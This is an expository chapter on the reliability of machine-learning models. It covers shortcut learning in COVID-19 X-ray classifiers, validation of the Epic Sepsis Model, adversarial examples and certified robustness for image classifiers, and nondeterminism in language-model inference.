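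The direction of the X-ray beam provides a simple example. The beam can pass through the chest from front to back or from back to front. In the Valencia data, 58.1% of the positive images were front-to-back, compared with 4.7% of the negative ones. Suppose a rule calls every front-to-back image positive and ignores everything else. If a is the share of positive images that are front-to-back and b is the share of negative ones, then

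$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1+a-b}{2}.$$

For Valencia this gives an AUC of 0.77, although the rule uses no information about the lungs. Any large random split of the Valencia data would confirm that result. In the other dataset, the shares were 26% for the online collection and 40% for the US hospital, so the AUC falls to about 0.43, worse than guessing. The 26% covers the whole online collection, about a quarter of which was not positive. Testing the rule at another site would immediately show that it fails there.

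A test at another site can still miss a shortcut that works in both places. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in both datasets. If men were more likely to be infected in both, a model could use sex to raise its score without detecting any disease. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They assumed that shortcuts caused the whole drop in performance between datasets, but unfamiliar image quality could have caused some of it, so the estimate is uncertain.

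Better data collection would prevent some shortcuts. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images. If the proportions are similar everywhere, recognising the hospital doesn't help a model classify the images. DeGrave and Janizek also want clinicians to help identify possible shortcuts.

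Researchers can also check the data for shortcuts before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for one shortcut. The paper reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. A clean result rules out only the shortcuts that researchers tested for.

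### The Epic Sepsis Model

The X-ray models stayed mostly in research, but hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is organ damage caused by an extreme reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released the model in 2018. It calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. The first version was a logistic regression, which multiplies items in the patient's record by fixed coefficients and converts the total into a risk.

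Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed and validated its sepsis model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test. They applied the model to 38,455 stays at their own hospital from December 2018 to October 2019, and 2,552 of these involved sepsis.

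Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63 (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709). It still produced alerts in 18% of hospital stays (6,971), and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

Epic replied that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration, had not tuned the model for their hospital, and had picked a low threshold that would suit a team willing to check many patients. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might have missed.

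The threshold can't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on it. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. Finding the 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time is a real benefit, but it would have meant alerts in 38 hospital stays for each such patient.

### Predicting what doctors already suspect

Much of the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's may come from how each defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the moment when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and didn't count alerts as successes if they came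 after a clinician had acted. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the first model's use of antibiotic orders as a predictor among the possible reasons for its weakness. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order enters the patient's record, and the risk score goes up. If the hospital later records sepsis, the high score looks like a successful prediction, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

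Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that, in a second Michigan study, the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) concludes that the software can't tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment.

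Antibiotic orders are a shortcut if the model is meant to give early warning. Unlike the X-ray markers, this shortcut works in almost any hospital, because doctors everywhere treat patients they think have sepsis. Testing the model at another hospital would not reveal the shortcut if the test also counted scores from after treatment had begun. The researchers found it by changing which predictions they counted.

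None of these studies shows that the model was overfitted. Its definition of sepsis, its inputs and differences between hospitals are enough to explain a poor result even without overfitting. Results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of the first version with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

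The same hospital can also change over time. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the model's alerts rose significantly at the start of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations. Staff had to deal with the sudden increase, though some of the extra alerts may have been justified, since many of the remaining patients were seriously ill.

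### A revised model, tuned to each hospital

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using one weighted sum, and engineers can adjust it with each hospital's past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had all adjusted it this way. For each system, they found the alert threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

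| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Threshold for catching 60% | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version also kept most of its accuracy, with AUCs from 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a blood lactate test.

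The thresholds differ so much that hospitals can't safely copy them from one another. At Michigan, a threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts was correct than at Oregon or Emory, partly because sepsis was rarer there. Suppose a model catches 60% of cases and gives false alarms for 6% of other patients. If 6.4% of patients have sepsis, about 41% of its alerts are correct. If only 1.8% do, about 15% of its alerts are correct. A locked model can therefore be less useful at one hospital than at another even if it detects sepsis equally well at both.

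The results also leave out some patients because, on Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if no blood count was available. At Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases, so a threshold that caught 60% of the rest would have caught about 42% of all cases. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients before relying on it. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

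### Planned changes and monitoring

The FDA's current answer to the problem of updating locked models is the predetermined change control plan. A maker submits the plan with its application to sell the device. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the agency recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of the changes the maker intends to make
- the methods it will use to develop, validate and introduce them
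- an assessment of their effects.

The FDA issued the latest version of this guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that under such a plan, the maker can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. Other changes may still need one. The guidance also covers labelling and the maker's quality controls.

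A plan could, for example, allow a maker to retrain an X-ray model for scanners from another manufacturer. How well the plan protects patients depends on its validation method. If the maker tests each new version on a random split of its own images, a model that relies on side markers will pass. Tests at hospitals that supplied no training data would be much more likely to reveal the problem.

Monitoring a model after release can reveal unplanned changes. The FDA's 2019 paper proposed that makers track how their models perform in real use. A hospital can notice a jump in alerts within days, but accuracy is harder to measure because alerts can influence the diagnosis. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to do both, which could make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found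 no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

Regulators are still developing the rules on monitoring. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them once they are on the market (FDA, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. These rules apply only to software that legally counts as a medical device. US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, so hospitals can use certain prediction tools that the FDA has never reviewed.

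## Small changes to an image, and classifiers with guarantees

Someone who knows an image classifier's parameters can usually alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet the classifier labels it wrongly. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. The classifier is still deterministic, because it labels the original correctly and the altered copy wrongly every time. But it isn't stable, because its label changes within a tiny distance ε of the original.

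### Many small steps in one direction

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and labels the picture "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose also that every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and that a picture of a dog scores −1.5.

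Now raise each number by 0.01 if its weight is positive and lower it by 0.01 if its weight is negative. Either way, each input adds 0.001 to the score, so the total rises by

$$3072 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 3.072.$$

The score goes from −1.5 to +1.57, and the answer changes from "dog" to "cat". A step of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, and a step half that size would also have changed the answer.

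Random changes of the same size barely affect the score. If each number moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.1 × 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.055. Testing the classifier on slightly noisy photographs would therefore not reveal the problem.

The fourth-degree polynomial was unstable because it bent sharply to reach every point, but this classifier is fragile even though it is linear. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general rule that with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε can move the score by εmn. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since engineers design them to be almost linear to make them easy to train.

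### The early attacks

The name "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network f answer l:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,$$

with all pixel values staying between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is too hard, so they used an approximate method. It found a barely visible change for every image they tried, on every network. They could make AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich".

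They also compared these changes with random noise on two small networks that read handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors. Chosen changes with a typical size of about 0.06 made the networks misclassify every image.

Images altered to mislead one network often misled others, including networks of a different design and networks trained on entirely different examples, which suggests that such weak spots are not just quirks of a particular training run. The rate varied from 2% to 87% among six digit classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are "not just the results of overfitting".

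Goodfellow and colleagues then used the linear explanation to build a much faster attack. It computes how the training loss J, which measures the network's error, would change with each input, and moves every input by ε in the direction that increases the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J\bigr).$$

With ε = 0.25, a network that normally misclassified about 1% of handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adversarial training, which adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data, cut the error on altered images to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise instead left that error between 86% and 90%, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel out.

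### Accidents of fitting or real patterns

If adversarial examples exploit accidents of the training set, more data should eventually remove them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many of them exploit real patterns instead. A feature, in their terms, is any number f(x) that one can compute from an image, scaled to average zero. If the label y is +1 or −1, a feature is useful when

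$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0,$$

which means that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. A feature can be useful without being robustly useful, and ordinary training has no reason to avoid it.

To test this, the researchers built a training set that looks completely mislabelled:

1. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and choose another class, say "cat".
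2. Alter the picture slightly, so that an ordinary network labels it "cat".
3. Put it in the new training set with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on unaltered pictures with their true labels.

If the alterations were meaningless, the new network should do no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. When the researchers chose the wrong classes at random, the network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for normal training. A little of that accuracy may have come from traces of visible features, so the researchers also tried giving every class one fixed wrong label, which meant that relying on visible features would lower the score. The network still reached 43.7%.

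The network had learned patterns that also occur in new, unaltered pictures, so they are not accidents of the sample, and relying on them is not overfitting. Unlike a shortcut such as posture in the Covid images, they keep working on ordinary pictures and fail only when someone deliberately alters the picture. Separately trained networks would tend to learn the same patterns, which would explain why adversarial examples carry over between networks.

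The experiment doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran built some that contain no useful pattern. People can also sometimes see the patterns. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the alterations made for several networks can reveal recognisable shapes, such as a frog. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the computer's label more often than chance for most of the images tested. Researchers still debate the explanation, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) names another candidate in its title. Superposition is the idea that a network stores more features than it has room to keep separate.

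### The state of robustness in 2026

Adversarial training remains the most widely studied defence. The modern version minimises the loss after the worst change the attacker is allowed to make:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y)\Bigr].$$

Finding the exact maximum is usually impractical, so engineers run an attack at each training step and train on the result.

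In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every model with the same combination of four attacks. The table gives averages for the three groups in which the attacker may change each colour value by a fixed amount. The last column shows how much accuracy on unaltered pictures the models lost compared with the same or a similar network trained in the ordinary way.

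| Pictures | Largest change per value | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust of the ranked CIFAR-10 models was 93.6% accurate on unaltered pictures and 75.3% accurate under attack. The best ordinary classifier was 99.5% accurate on unaltered pictures, about six points higher. The ranked models date from 2018 to 2024, so the figures may miss newer methods. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), earlier work found that accuracy under attack grows with the size of the model and the dataset but levels off near 90%, partly because some of the altered pictures also mislead people.

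A score under attack can also be too optimistic, because a stronger attack might succeed where these four failed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that many defences looked effective until someone designed a better attack. Only a proof that covers every possible change within ε can rule that out.

### How a verifier proves that an answer is stable

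A verifier is a program that looks for such a proof. It can't try every altered image, so it works out limits on what each layer of the network could produce. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, illustrate the methods with a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Its units replace negative numbers with zero, as those of many real networks do. Three of them compute

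$$z_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad z_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad z_3=\max(0,\,z_1+3z_2).$$

Suppose the network's answer would change only if z₃ rose above 6.5. The simplest method bounds each unit separately. Both sums in the first layer lie between −2 and 2, so z₁ and z₂ lie between 0 and 2, and z₃ is at most 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. Since 8 is above 6.5, this bound can't prove that the answer stays the same. The true maximum of z₃ is below 8 because z₁ and z₂ can't both be 2 at once, as z₁ = 2 needs x₂ = 1 and z₂ = 2 needs x₂ = −1.

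A better method keeps track of how the units depend on the inputs. For any h between −2 and 2, max(0, h) is at most h/2 + 1. Using this line for both units gives

$$z_1+3z_2 \;\le\; 2x_1 - x_2 + 4 \;\le\; 7,$$

which is closer but still above 6.5.

The verifier can now split the problem into four cases, according to whether x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are positive or negative. In each case the network is a linear function, so its maximum is easy to find. The largest values of z₃ are 0, 2, 6 and 6. No allowed input takes z₃ above 6, so the answer can't change.

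For an image classifier, the verifier bounds the gap between the predicted class's score and every other class's score over all images within ε of the original. A network with k undecided units can have up to 2^k cases, so verifiers split a case only when its bound is too loose to show whether the prediction is stable. The time needed can still grow exponentially with network size. A verifier is sound if it never certifies an unstable prediction as stable, and complete if it can always determine stability given enough time. In practice, it may run out of time and return no answer.

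### Ten networks with almost the same accuracy

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) measured how much robustness depends on the random seed. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, changing only the seed. They checked each network on the same 100 test images, giving a verifier five minutes per image to prove that no change of up to ε per pixel could alter the network's answer. A network's certified robustness is the share of images for which the verifier succeeded.

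The ten networks had an average accuracy of 99.468%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At ε = 0.007, their certified robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. This is an extreme case of underspecification, because networks with nearly the same accuracy on the ordinary test differed widely in how many of their answers the verifier could guarantee.

Le and Cao repeated the experiment with ten networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.198 points. To test whether a network that did well on some images would also do well on others, Le and Cao split each set of 100 images in half and correlated the networks' results on the two halves. The table shows all three MNIST settings and some of the Mars settings.

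| Images | ε | Average certified | Standard deviation | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.966 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.834 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.311 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.733 |

On the digits, the differences between networks are clearly real. If a network's results on different images were independent, chance would move its certified share by at most 5 points on 100 images, far less than the observed 28.9. The high correlations also suggest that the differences are real. On the Mars images at ε = 0.0006, the same calculation gives up to 4.9 points, close to the observed 5.9. Much of the weak agreement there could therefore come from having only 50 images in each half.

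Le and Cao conclude that picking the seed with the best certified robustness is unsound and may not produce a better network. Their conclusion fits the Mars results better than the digit results, where the networks that did best on one half of the images also did best on the other half. An engineer could reasonably keep the most robust digit network if tests on new images confirm the choice.

The study used only ten seeds and one network design. Ten networks are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, so the true value could plausibly be as low as 20, rather than the estimated 28.9. The accuracies are close partly by design, because Le and Cao stopped training each digit network when it reached 99.4%. Some networks may also be as stable as the others but harder to verify within the five-minute limit.

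Le and Cao also looked at 11 papers that claimed improvements in certified robustness. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, and none of the papers reported the uncertainty of its result. This is a good reason to train with several seeds before claiming progress. But those papers used methods designed to make networks robust, whereas Le and Cao describe ordinary training, so the papers' results could vary less.

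### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Verifiers usually prove statements about a network that calculates with exact numbers. Computers round, however, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave differently depending on that order or on the precision of the numbers. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

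Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether rounding also matters for ordinary networks. The method in question relies on a number L that limits how fast the network's output can change. If the predicted class leads every rival by a margin m, and moving the input by a distance d can shrink that margin by at most Ld, then the answer is stable within ε whenever

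$$m > L\varepsilon.$$

Murray tested a program that performs this check in exact arithmetic and whose code has been mathematically proved correct. The program still issued false certificates for three ordinary networks, but only for distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual distances for those networks, 0.14 to 0.3, Murray searched for ordinary digital images that would contradict a certificate and found none.

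An attacker who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and changed the output layer to subtract the effect. The two steps cancel almost completely in exact arithmetic, but in rounded arithmetic they leave errors about a million times larger than before. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. A similar trick on a CIFAR-10 network produced false certificates for at least 370 images, 7.9% of those certified.

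Murray's remedy is to require a larger margin. If E₀ limits the effect of rounding at the image itself and E₁ limits it anywhere within ε, the check becomes

$$m > L\varepsilon + E_0 + E_1.$$

This lowered the share of certified images only from 95.74% to 95.50% on MNIST, but from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 drop comes largely from cautious limits on rounding error, not from images that rounding makes unstable. When Murray measured some of the rounding errors by comparing the network with a more precise run, the certified share rose to 32.95%.

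Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general software-checking tools on this task. Most attempts ended without a verdict, and some verdicts were wrong. In one configuration, the tool CBMC gave 371 correct verdicts and 121 incorrect ones.

### Adding noise and taking a majority

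Cohen and colleagues avoid the difficulty of analysing a large network by building a new classifier around it. Take any classifier f and an image x, add random noise to every colour value, and record the label that f returns. Repeat this with fresh noise. The new classifier g returns the label that f gives most often:

$$g(x) = \text{the class } c \text{ that maximises } \Pr[f(x+\text{noise})=c].$$

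The noise follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. This method is called randomised smoothing.

If f gives the leading label to a share p of the noisy copies, and p is more than half, then g gives the same answer for every image within a distance

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326, so R is about 1.16. Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A distance of 1 is enough to change one colour value from 0 to 255, or 1,000 values by 8 each.

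The guarantee holds because noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily. Suppose an attacker moves x by δ. The classifier f that would lose the most votes is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and even for that one the leading label keeps a share of

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is more than one half whenever δ is shorter than R. In the example, a change of length 1 would leave the leading label with at least 63% of the votes. The proof doesn't depend on how f works, so f can be a network of any size.

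Noise alone doesn't make a classifier robust. For example, smoothing doesn't change the answers of any linear classifier with two classes. With σ = 0.5, noise typically changes the score of the linear classifier of cats and dogs by about 2.77, so about 71% of the noisy copies keep the label "dog". The formula then gives R = 0.27, which is exactly the distance from the picture to the boundary between the two answers. The harmful change of 0.01 per value has a length of 0.55, which is greater than R, so it still changes the label. To make their networks robust, Cohen and colleagues trained them on noisy images, so that f would usually recognise the object despite the noise.

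### Where chance enters

The smoothed classifier g is itself deterministic, because its answer depends on exact probabilities and not on any particular noise. But nobody can calculate those probabilities for a large neural network, so a program has to estimate them from random samples. To certify an image, it does the following:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and choose the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
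3. From the count, calculate a lower limit for p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the label and the distance R for that limit. Otherwise, abstain.

The new copies in step 2 prevent selection bias, as fresh test data do for a model chosen by its validation score. If 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the chosen label, the lower limit is about 0.99, and the certified distance for σ = 0.5 is 1.16.

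The remaining chance of error comes entirely from the sampling. Each certification has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a distance within which g's answer changes. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet pictures for each noise level, so the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5 per noise level. If the lower limit is right, the guarantee covers every change within the distance, even one chosen to fool the classifier, but it doesn't ensure that the label is correct.

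The table shows their results on ImageNet. A picture counts as certified if its label is correct and guaranteed up to the stated distance.

| Distance | Noise σ | Correct and certified | Correct without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows guarantees over longer distances but hides more of the picture, so accuracy falls. D'Amour and colleagues trained ordinary copies of the same type of network, which averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds.

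Giving an answer without a certificate is much faster. With 100 noisy copies per picture, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can't alter g's answer with a change shorter than R, but can still bring the vote so close to even that the program, which relies on random samples, usually abstains.

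## Language models with the randomness switched off

Language models use random numbers to vary their answers, unlike randomised smoothing, which uses them to make an image classifier more stable. Engineers who want the same answer every time usually switch the randomness off, but the answers often still vary. Engineers can remove the remaining variation, though this slows the model somewhat, and it doesn't make the answers correct or stop them from changing when someone rewords the question.

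### From scores to words

A language model writes one token at a time. It reads the text so far and computes a score ℓ_i for every token i in its vocabulary. The program that runs the model turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}.$$

The program then draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The number T is called the temperature. Suppose only three tokens are possible and their scores are 3, 2 and 0. At T = 1, the first has a probability of 71% and the second 26%. At T = 0.5, the first token's probability rises to 88%.

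As the temperature T approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 100%. By convention, a temperature of zero therefore means that the program always takes the highest-scoring token. Because this involves no random draw, the same prompt should always produce the same text.

### One prompt, 1,000 times

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports a test of that expectation. The researchers gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

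All 1,000 texts began with the same 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, because Queens is part of New York City. The texts diverged further after that.

The researchers then altered the software so that it always did its additions in the same order, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model on one graphics processor, generating 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first altered version. Improving one component cut that to 42 seconds.

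### Why other users matter

As in training, rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines gives an extreme example:

$$(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}=0, \qquad 0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})=0.1.$$

In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰, so it disappears.

According to Thinking Machines, the calculations used to generate text don't normally depend on which of a graphics processor's many parallel cores finishes first. When its researchers multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, they got exactly the same result each time. A common explanation for varying output had been that each core adds its result to a running total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition changes from run to run.

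The order of addition depends on the size of the batch, which is the group of users' requests that a server handles together. With a large batch, each core can add up all the numbers for its own share of the requests. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then combines the parts.

If one core adds 0.1, 10²⁰, −10²⁰ and 0.1 from left to right, it gets 0.1. If one core adds the first two numbers and another adds the last two, they get 10²⁰ and −10²⁰, which add up to 0. The exact answer is 0.2. Real models add numbers that are much closer in size, so the differences are far smaller.

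A request can therefore get slightly different scores in a batch of five than in a batch of fifty, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. The server as a whole is deterministic, because the same set of requests always gives the same answers. But each user controls only one of those requests, so they see answers that vary for no apparent reason.

### Near ties between tokens

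These small differences usually leave the top token unchanged. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models on general-knowledge questions while varying the other requests in the batch. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. Much of this pattern follows from the formula that converts scores to probabilities. If only two tokens are plausible and the first has probability p, a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. The change is about 0.25δ when p is 0.5 and 0.01δ when p is 0.99.

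At temperature zero, the text changes only when the two leading tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a shift of a tenth of a percentage point reverses their order. The model then continues with a different recipe, because every later score depends on the text so far.

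In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a busy server, and compared each pair of answers. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched for all 512 tokens. After the first difference, most pairs diverged almost completely. Longer answers are more likely to change because they contain more possible ties. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing, a 1,000-token answer would stay the same only 37% of the time.

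The differences can affect test scores as well as wording. Companies often split a large model across several graphics processors, and the number of processors also changes the order of addition. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only this number moved one model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition by more than 4%. The competition has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves a run's score by 3.3 points.

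### Fixing the order of addition

Thinking Machines' remedy is called batch-invariant computation. The software adds up each request's numbers in an order that doesn't depend on the size of the batch. The hardest part is attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. To keep all the processor's cores busy, ordinary software might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 in one batch and into a different number of parts in another. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts, so it always divides 1,000 tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

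Making answers repeatable requires giving up some of the techniques that make graphics processors fast. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second for 11 simultaneous requests. When just one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower software, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second.

Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text as usual and then checks it. The check recalculates a fixed number of tokens at a time, so it always adds in the same order. If a token differs, the program goes back to that point and continues from there. More than half of the requests never needed a correction, and requests that don't have to be repeatable can skip the check. *MarginGate* (2026) reduces the checking further by recalculating a token only when the gap between the leading scores is below a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold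 from trial runs, so a change at a wider gap could go undetected.

Another approach keeps the shape of the batch constant. Most of these calculations add numbers in the same order for every batch of a given shape, so an engineer can keep the order fixed by filling the empty places in a small batch with dummy requests. *CoRun* (2026) uses this kind of padding to recover speed on three large models. *BlockLock* (November 2026) gives the most recent measurements of the slowdown, from models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in batches of four. The batch-invariant mode of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, more than doubled the response time, while fixing the shape of the batch added 5.4% to 6.9%.

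None of this helps if the number of processors changes. Zhang and colleagues therefore arrange the additions in a fixed tree. With eight partial sums, for example, the order is always

$$\bigl((a+b)+(c+d)\bigr)+\bigl((e+f)+(g+h)\bigr).$$

The result is the same to the last digit whether one processor calculates the whole tree, two take half each, or eight start with one partial sum each.

### What repeatability is good for

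If an engineer can reproduce a faulty answer exactly, they can change one part of the system at a time until the fault disappears. Without repeatability, the answer might change for an unrelated reason.

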